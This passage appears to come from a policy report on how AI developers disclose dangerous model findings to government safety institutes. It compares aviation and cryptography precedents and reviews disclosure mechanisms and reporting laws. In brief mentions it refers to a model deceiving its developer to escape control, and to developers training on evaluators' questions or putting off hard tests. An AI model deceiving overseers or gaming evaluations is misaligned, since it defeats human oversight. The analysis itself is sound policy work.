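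The NSA supplied the points in the standard without publicly proving how it had picked them. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the danger at a conference in 2007, but the standard stayed in force for another six years. In September 2013 news organisations reported that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a back door, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept a copy of *d*, but NIST soon advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard.

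#### The 2014 review

In April 2014 NIST's director asked its outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how the institute developed encryption standards. The committee recruited a panel of experts, who each wrote an assessment. The committee's July 2014 report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, drew on these assessments for its recommendations.

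The experts found that NIST had relied too much on the NSA's cryptographers and should have paid more attention to outside criticism, Threatpost reported. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* adds that NIST lacked in-house expertise in some areas of cryptography. NIST acknowledges in a summary on its website that it included the algorithm despite known concerns in the field about its security.

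NIST could not cut its ties to the NSA, because a 2002 law requires it to consult the NSA and others to avoid conflicting standards. The committee recommended that NIST keep taking the NSA's advice but be able "to assess it and reject it when warranted", according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). NIST needed more cryptographers of its own and more help from academics and industry to do this. The committee's chairman doubted that NIST had the resources to do everything people expected of its security standards and called the job "mission impossible".

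The following February, NIST (2015) reported to the committee on its response. By then it had published a draft of new procedures for developing standards, which it completed in 2016. The procedures commit NIST to publishing drafts, inviting public comment and keeping an open record of how it develops each standard.

#### What happened to trust

The affair damaged NIST's reputation among cryptographers, and the NSA's even more. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from several allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were resisting two new NSA encryption methods at the International Organization for Standardization. Some mentioned Dual_EC_DRBG. The organisation rejected both methods the next year.

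NIST regained much of the trust it had lost. In 2016 it invited researchers everywhere to propose encryption methods that would withstand quantum computers. It received 82 proposals, many from outside the US, and published the first three standards in August 2024, after researchers had spent years publicly trying to break the candidates. Some distrust persisted, and in 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who had taken part in the competition, sued NIST for records of the NSA's role in it.

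Researchers therefore kept submitting their best work to an institute that intelligence officers had apparently deceived. But they risked little by doing so, because cryptographers publish their methods and the NSA would have seen the proposals anyway. An AI developer takes a greater risk when it shows CAISI an unfixed flaw, because it is trusting CAISI to keep the flaw secret.

Dual_EC_DRBG is more relevant to what a government institute tells the public than to what companies tell the institute. Outside experts warned NIST openly, and it published the standard anyway. None is known to have withheld a warning because of the NSA. If CAISI depended on NSA specialists whose conclusions its own staff couldn't check, it could similarly pass on a judgement that served the NSA's interests. If a developer stopped valuing CAISI's opinion of its model as a result, it would have less reason to share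 bad news with CAISI.

The affair also gives AI developers a concrete reason to take seriously the possibility that intelligence agencies will use what they disclose. The NSA apparently put its interest in reading foreign communications ahead of its duty to protect American ones. It could face a similar choice over a weakness in an AI model that many foreign companies use.

### Pilots, their regulator and NASA

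Aviation offers the clearest case of a government separating the collection of reports from an agency that people feared, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA writes American aviation rules and can suspend the licence of a pilot who breaks them.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after the controller cleared them for the approach. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

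The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited protection from punishment. Pilots were still reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could ground them. The FAA concluded that people would trust the programme more if somebody else received the reports, so it asked NASA to collect them. NASA does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and NASA still runs it with FAA funding.

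#### Names and immunity

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member can send NASA a form describing a dangerous situation or a mistake. Their name and contact details go on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the person for more detail. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it and keeps no copy. It also removes details that might identify the person, such as the airline and the exact date, before adding the report to a public database. NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who sent in a report.

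Reports about accidents and crimes are exceptions. NASA passes accident reports, with names, to the accident investigators and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. The system therefore covers mistakes that could have led to an accident, but not accidents themselves.

The returned strip is valuable to the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, the strip proves that the pilot reported it. The FAA's advisory circular on the programme says it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

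- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unfit or unqualified
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA can still record that a violation happened. A separate federal aviation regulation bars it from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. Pilots therefore get three protections: NASA hides who they are, the FAA may not use their reports against them, and they avoid most penalties if the FAA learns of the violation from another source.

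#### How many people report

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now gets around 100,000 a year, for a total of roughly two million since 1976. Part of the growth came from airlines' own reporting programmes, which forward copies to NASA, so the increase overstates how much more willing pilots have become to write to the government. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't measure how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it.

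A great many people admit mistakes under this arrangement, but we can't tell from the figures which part of it persuades them. Pilots have a strong selfish reason to report, since the strip can save them from a suspension. But the FAA had also offered some protection in its own programme, and still thought it necessary to hand the reports to NASA. That programme ran for only a year, so nobody can say how pilots would have responded had it lasted longer.

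A pilot is also much easier to keep anonymous than one of a handful of AI developers. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report about a confusing runway sign and publish the rest, because thousands of pilots might have written it. The hazards pilots report could also kill them, whereas a developer's executives are seldom personally harmed by their model.

### Intelligence use or punishment

Pilots feared losing their licences, and companies calling the NCSC feared fines. American companies sharing cyber threat data worried about regulators, prosecutors and competitors. In all three cases, those with something to report mainly feared punishment or commercial loss, even where an intelligence agency received the information directly.

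The aviation case best supports the idea that closeness to a feared agency reduces candour. The FAA believed that its own presence was discouraging pilots from reporting, so it gave up control of the reports. However, the FAA was a regulator, not an intelligence agency. The NCSC is the best evidence against the narrower claim that intelligence ties by themselves silence companies. It is part of an intelligence agency, yet its lawyers' and officials' assurances have concentrated on keeping a regulator out. The American sharing service is weaker evidence against the same claim, because its participation figures depend so much on poor management and a few large contributors.

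Dual_EC_DRBG is the exception, because the suspected harm in that case was intelligence use. The case shows that the danger is real, but not that experts responded by withholding information. They may have had no reason to, since their work was public. Companies that share ordinary threat indicators may also lose little if the NSA sees them. An unfixed weakness in an AI model would be more useful to an intelligence agency than the experts' public work or ordinary threat indicators, so AI developers could reasonably worry more about intelligence use than these groups did.

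How much an intelligence agency differs from a regulator also depends on its powers. GCHQ has no known power to delay a British company's product, but the NSA's director decides which American models count as covered. American developers may therefore fear the NSA for the same reason that pilots feared the FAA.

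## Measures proposed to keep disclosure flowing

A government that wants more candour from AI developers can make their disclosures less likely to reach other agencies, reduce the damage if they do, or give developers more in return. It can also require disclosure by law instead of relying on goodwill. Proposals of all these kinds exist, but few have been tried on AI companies.

### Controlling where a disclosure goes

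The institutes could begin with a rule for their own sharing. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, drafted one for the international network of government AI institutes. Under this rule, the institutes check whether an item contains a company's proprietary information and whether a leak would help someone build more capable or more dangerous systems. If neither is true, as with evaluation standards, they share the item by default. If either is clearly true, as with test results for an unreleased model, they withhold it or give it only to a trusted ally. They decide unclear cases one by one.

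Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares too widely, especially if it has no power to compel them or doesn't know what to ask for. She infers this from companies' incentives and has no data on it. Her rule is also designed for foreign institutes, where the main danger is a leak. The NSA is probably better at keeping secrets than CAISI, so a rule against leaks would not reassure a developer worried about what the NSA itself might do.

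A developer could ask the institute to notify it before sharing anything with another agency. American agencies already notify companies when a member of the public requests the companies' confidential information, and this procedure could be extended to requests from other agencies. The institute would tell the developer what it planned to share, with whom and why. The developer would then have perhaps two weeks to object, or to fix any flaw the information would reveal, before the institute decided whether to share it. A flaw that took ten days to fix would be fixed before the other agency learned of it.

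No published rule in either country requires this, though CAISI's unpublished agreements might. Security officials could reasonably object that some dangers can't wait two weeks, or that warning the developer might expose a secret investigation. In those cases the institute could share first and notify the developer later. If NSA specialists join a test, the institute would have to give the developer a list of who will attend beforehand.

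### A go-between

O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a go-between after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They modelled it on the way security researchers report software flaws:

1. Someone finds a dangerous capability in a model and reports it to a single coordinating office. The finder could be the developer, an outside evaluator or a whistleblower.
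2. The office judges how serious the report is and sends it to a working group of agencies responsible for that type of danger.
3. The group verifies the finding and prepares defences with the developer, ideally before the capability becomes widely known.

They estimated that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They wanted Congress to make reporting compulsory but also described a voluntary version. Congress has not created the office.

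The design guards better against leaks than against penalties. CISA would lead the working group on cyber attacks, with offices from the Energy and Treasury departments, and the NSA is not listed as a member. But the Justice Department would join any group when criminal proceedings might follow, and an office of BIS, the export-control bureau, would sit in the groups on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The paper also lists new export controls and sharing information with allied intelligence services as possible government responses to a report. The design would have given little protection to a developer in Anthropic's position in June 2026.

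In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues saw the US institute as one possible home for the office, partly because NIST is not a regulator, so companies might be less wary of it. That argument is weaker now that the commerce secretary, who oversees both NIST and BIS, has used export controls against a model that CAISI had tested.

A private body could do the job instead, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association that the leading developers founded. A university centre at Carnegie Mellon already coordinates reports of software flaws. A private coordinator would need no legislation and could hire more easily, but the paper argues for a government office because the reports would need very strong security. Companies outside the Forum might not share with it, and its members have hesitated to show one another their test results for fear of losing trade secrets or breaking antitrust law. To address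 the antitrust problem, the paper proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC issue a public clarification, as they did for cyber threat information in 2014. An industry body would also have to persuade the public that it passed on bad news about its own members.

The Treasury-led clearinghouse is the only one of these go-betweens that the US government has ordered. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the June order gave officials 30 days to set up a body to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those it found, and help distribute patches. The Treasury heads it in consultation with the NSA and others, so it does not keep reports away from the intelligence agencies.

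Its scope is also narrower than CAISI's. It deals with vulnerabilities in other companies' software, including those that AI models find, and has no stated role in reporting a model's own dangerous behaviour. A developer could use it to get 40 newly discovered vulnerabilities fixed without handing over the model that discovered them, but anyone told of the vulnerabilities would know that the developer had a model capable of finding them.

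### Testing without handing over the model

On 27 March 2026 CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data that its owners don't want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous tests of AI systems when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential for commercial or national security reasons.

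Testing a model normally requires one side to trust the other. Either the developer hands over its model, or the tester sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them and train the model to do well on them. OpenMined's method uses an enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer puts its model in the enclave, and the tester adds its questions. Both approve the program that will run, and cryptographic checks confirm that the enclave is running it. The questions then go to the model inside the enclave.

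Google DeepMind tried double-blind evaluation in 2026, when Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the non-profit AVERI tested one of its lighter models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. Anthropic and AISI had tried the method in 2024, but only with public material, including GPT-2, a model from 2019. CAISI has announced research with OpenMined but has not announced a test of an unreleased American model using this method.

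The method protects weights well, which removes one of the larger risks of classified testing, but it does not ensure that the developer sees the findings. A government tester can learn that a model will write code to attack a power station, and the developer may not learn which questions produced that answer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, recommend the method for sensitive work such as cyber security tests and tests by government bodies, where this imbalance would matter most. The two sides could agree beforehand that certain results also go to the developer, but they would need to put this in a contract because the enclave does not provide for it.

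### Limiting what agencies may do with a report

A use limit allows other agencies to see a disclosure but restricts what they can do with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting the information-sharing agreements that the Department of Homeland Security already signs with companies. The developer would promise accurate and complete reports. The agencies would promise to use the information only for purposes listed in the agreement and to keep it from outsiders, including competitors. An agency that broke a promise would have to tell the coordinating office immediately, and an investigation would follow.

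The agencies' promise about how they will use disclosures applies only "to the extent this is legally feasible". An agreement with a company can't remove powers that Congress has given the commerce secretary, so a reliable bar on using disclosures for export controls would need a statute. The 2015 law on cyber threat data is a partial precedent, since it stops regulators from using what companies share to act against the companies' lawful conduct. A similar clause for AI could prevent BIS from relying on anything a developer had voluntarily told CAISI, unless the danger was imminent.

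Such a clause would not have saved Fable, because officials had Amazon's report and could have relied on that. Officials also can't forget what they have read, and they could still use a finding they may not cite to decide where to look. The government would, however, have had to show where its evidence came from. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS could not have just pointed to CAISI when asked about the basis for the order. Other developers would then have known whether Anthropic's openness had been used against it.

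The exception for imminent danger could easily defeat the rule, since the officials who acted in June presumably thought the danger was imminent. Congress could require a written justification from someone outside the department that wants the control, and have the control lapse after a few weeks unless officials find independent evidence. But few people would want an exception so narrow that a government could not legally act if it learned from the developer that a model could shut down hospitals.

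In Britain a contract would achieve even less, because the Counter-Terrorism Act allows AISI's staff to give GCHQ information even if they have promised confidentiality. Parliament would have to amend the Act, or GCHQ would have to commit publicly to limits, as its National Cyber Security Centre did on sharing information with the data protection regulator.

Leaving details out of reports would also limit the harm agencies could do with them. O'Brien and colleagues propose telling developers to omit a model's architecture, training data and training methods, since defenders don't need them and thieves would want them. This is the easiest of the proposals to adopt, and the institutes would lose little by it. It would not protect information about the capability itself, which reports have to include.

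Removing the company's name does less to hide its identity when there are so few developers, but it works better when several models share a weakness. An institute could wait until it had found the same flaw in three companies' models, then circulate the method without naming any of them. In the meantime, though, the first company's flaw would stay secret and might go unfixed elsewhere.

### Something in return

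Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal to the White House, companies would receive classified intelligence about threats in return for working with the government. The government usually shares such intelligence by giving some of a company's employees security clearances. Cleared employees could also read the results of classified tests on their company's model. Under the June order, the government shares those results only "as appropriate".

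When a developer reports a weakness, the institute could brief it on whether hostile groups are already using that weakness. This would reward candour rather than membership alone. CISA's disappointing experience with classified threat data suggests that the briefings would have to be specific. Giving more company staff security clearances would also tie the companies more closely to the agencies, which may please developers that want defence contracts but worry their customers abroad.

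### A legal footing for CAISI

On 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed his order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In it, OpenAI asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, and eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) summarised the difference between the plan and the order as OpenAI's preference for civilian scientists at CAISI over the NSA.

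CAISI would have a fixed time to finish its review. If it ran late, the developer could launch without penalty. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a launch, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Under this plan, a developer would know how long a review could last and who would decide whether to launch, both of which are uncertain under the order.

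OpenAI's plan would keep CAISI close to the security agencies. It wants those agencies to lend CAISI people and data immediately, and wants CAISI to have classified computers. The plan's section on CAISI sets no limits on how the agencies could use the findings. The plan also proposes that CAISI's director report directly to the commerce secretary or another cabinet member. Under the first option, the director would have reported to the official who signed the export-control letter to Anthropic ten days after the plan. A law that bars CAISI from blocking a model would not prevent the rest of the Commerce Department from doing so.

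OpenAI would gain from parts of the proposal because it has experience with CAISI's tests that smaller rivals lack. But the proposal would also subject it to compulsory tests and published results, more than it had to accept at the time.

Congress has considered smaller steps. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed. The draft Great American AI Act, which its sponsors had not formally introduced by the summer, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private organisations to audit developers. Transformer mentions no new confidentiality rule in either bill.

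The first bill also orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed other departments, including Energy, State and Defense. A move to Defense would separate the testers from BIS but put them in the same department as the NSA, so developers' views of the move would depend on which agency they feared more.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These "embedded" evaluators come from private organisations, have no known duty to inform an intelligence agency, and can't delay a launch.

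Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to provide embedded evaluators itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound. The institutes mostly see models near release. An evaluator inside the company can watch training and internal use, where a developer could most easily withhold bad news.

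Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given internal access to a team from METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish.

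OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, involves four organisations and has tighter limits. Apollo has six people there for four months, and the non-profit Transluce has a team there for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

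*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms negotiated with OpenAI on what Apollo can publish. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused. Outsiders then know there is something to ask about, and a company that expects them to think the worst has a reason to explain.

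The weak point is the evaluators' independence, because the companies choose them and have other business with some of them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, runs a joint business group with Anthropic, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a developer should do this work. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion. METR and Apollo have stronger claims to independence, but they also know that the company decides whether to invite them back.

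Embedded evaluators are only a partial substitute for disclosure to the institutes. AISI and CAISI can read what METR publishes, but the evidence behind it stays in the company. OpenAI proposes that certified private assessors give their findings to CAISI, which would use them in its work with national security agencies. That would make the institutes better informed, but anything a developer showed its assessors could then reach those agencies. Private assessment would therefore lose any advantage it had in getting disclosure from developers that wanted to avoid the agencies.

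### Compulsory reporting

Several governments have decided not to rely only on voluntary disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026 and issued binding requests for information that month.

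| Law | What a large developer must provide | Deadline for reporting incidents | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A public safety framework and a public report at each launch; incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incident reports and internal-use summaries exempt from public-records requests; trade secrets redacted from public documents |
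| New York, RAISE Act | A public safety framework; incident reports to a state office | 72 hours | Trade secrets redacted from public documents |
| EU, AI Act | Technical documents and answers on request; access for the Commission's own tests; reports of serious incidents | Without undue delay | Officials must protect trade secrets but may exchange information with national authorities |

Illinois's SB 315 is a similar measure. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described it as the most recent of three state measures moving towards a common baseline. OpenAI used the three as the model for a federal law with published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

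These laws protect companies' information from the public and competitors much more than from other parts of government. Under SB 53, California's emergency services office may pass incident reports to the federal government, though it must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The state's attorney general enforces the Act. None of these provisions limits how government may use the reports, and a developer that feared the NSA could not rely on SB 53 to keep a report from reaching it.

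#### What the laws miss

A reporting law covers only the incidents it defines, and these definitions are narrow. Under SB 53, an incident mostly means a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so it would count only if it met the test for deception. OpenAI's federal proposal would require reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models", which could leave out the research model behind most of the Hugging Face damage, although private assessors would also look at internal use.

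O'Brien and colleagues expected vague definitions to lead some companies to overwhelm officials with too much information, so that nobody could accuse them of hiding anything. Other companies might report too little because they weren't sure the law's protections covered what they had to say.

The EU's approach depends less on definitions. When the Commission asks a specific question, a developer that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This works only if officials know what to ask. In California's investigation of OpenAI, the company reportedly told the state about far more incidents than it had made public, which suggests that direct questions can get companies to disclose a good deal. But a company that expects its records to end up in a lawsuit can answer every question truthfully and still tell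 its staff to write less down.

AI developers have shown little sign so far of disclosing only what the law requires, though it is sometimes argued that a legal duty becomes the most a company will do. SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, and developers still gave AISI unreleased models and internal monitors that no Californian law required them to share. But they were under many other pressures that year, and SB 53 requires so little that a company could comply with almost no effort. A stricter law might have a stronger effect on what companies volunteer.

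### A cyber capability found a month before launch

Suppose that 30 days before a planned launch, a developer's staff discover that their new model can combine several small flaws in industrial software into an attack that shuts down a water plant. They had not expected this, and nobody outside the company knows.

*Under the present arrangement*, the developer has no federal duty to tell anyone about its finding. It can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can offer the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets the model, and the public launch will probably be delayed. The finding may reach the NSA, which has a say in the designation, and Commerce, which can restrict exports. Alternatively, the developer can say nothing for three weeks and then submit the finished model. That is arguably what officials wanted, since they have reportedly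 asked for models that are nearly ready to launch, but it leaves little time to warn water plant operators.

*Under a use limit*, the finding follows the same route, and the NSA may still learn of it. Commerce can't use the finding to justify an export control unless the department shows that the danger is imminent. A water plant attack is the kind of case where officials would claim this exception, so the developer's lawyers would study its wording.

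*Under compulsory reporting*, the outcome depends on which law applies. Under SB 53, the discovery is not an incident, because nothing has happened. California officials would probably first learn of it from the public report at launch, which would summarize it and perhaps redact the details. In Europe, the Commission could ask about the capability if it suspected one. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a law that covered capabilities as well as incidents, and only such a law would require a report on the day of discovery. In their version of this scenario, the developer tells the coordinating office, CISA confirms the finding, and agencies use the model to find and patch holes in critical infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have minimal effect.

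Their story leaves out what the developer loses by reporting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government review delays the launch by four weeks, and there is a 25% chance that officials then restrict the model for another eight. Reporting therefore delays the developer by an average of 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6 weeks. If the developer hides the capability and someone else finds it, officials take the model off the market for 12 weeks. A developer that cares only about delay will report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 6/12, or 50%.

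Suppose a use limit cuts the chance of a restriction from 25% to 5%, because officials can invoke the exception in only a fifth of the cases. The expected delay from reporting is then 4.4 weeks. For the compulsory law, suppose the fine is 3% of annual turnover, the EU's maximum, which is about a week and a half of a company's sales. If the new model would bring in a quarter of those sales, the fine equals the sales lost in about six more weeks of delay.

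| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Cost if hidden and found | Developer reports if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 50% |
| Use limit | 4.4 weeks | 12 weeks | 37% |
| Compulsory report of capabilities | 6 weeks | 18 weeks | 33% |
| Both | 4.4 weeks | 18 weeks | 24% |

On these numbers, the use limit and the fine work about equally well, and they work better together. Cutting the officials' review from four weeks to two would help as much as the fine, also lowering the threshold under the present arrangement to 33%. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly change the result for a large developer.

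All four thresholds apply only once the developer has made the discovery. A company that expected a report to delay its launch by six weeks could also put off its hardest cyber tests until afterwards, and a duty to report findings would not cover tests it hadn't run. OpenAI's plan for a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release would address this more directly, because CAISI would choose the tests.
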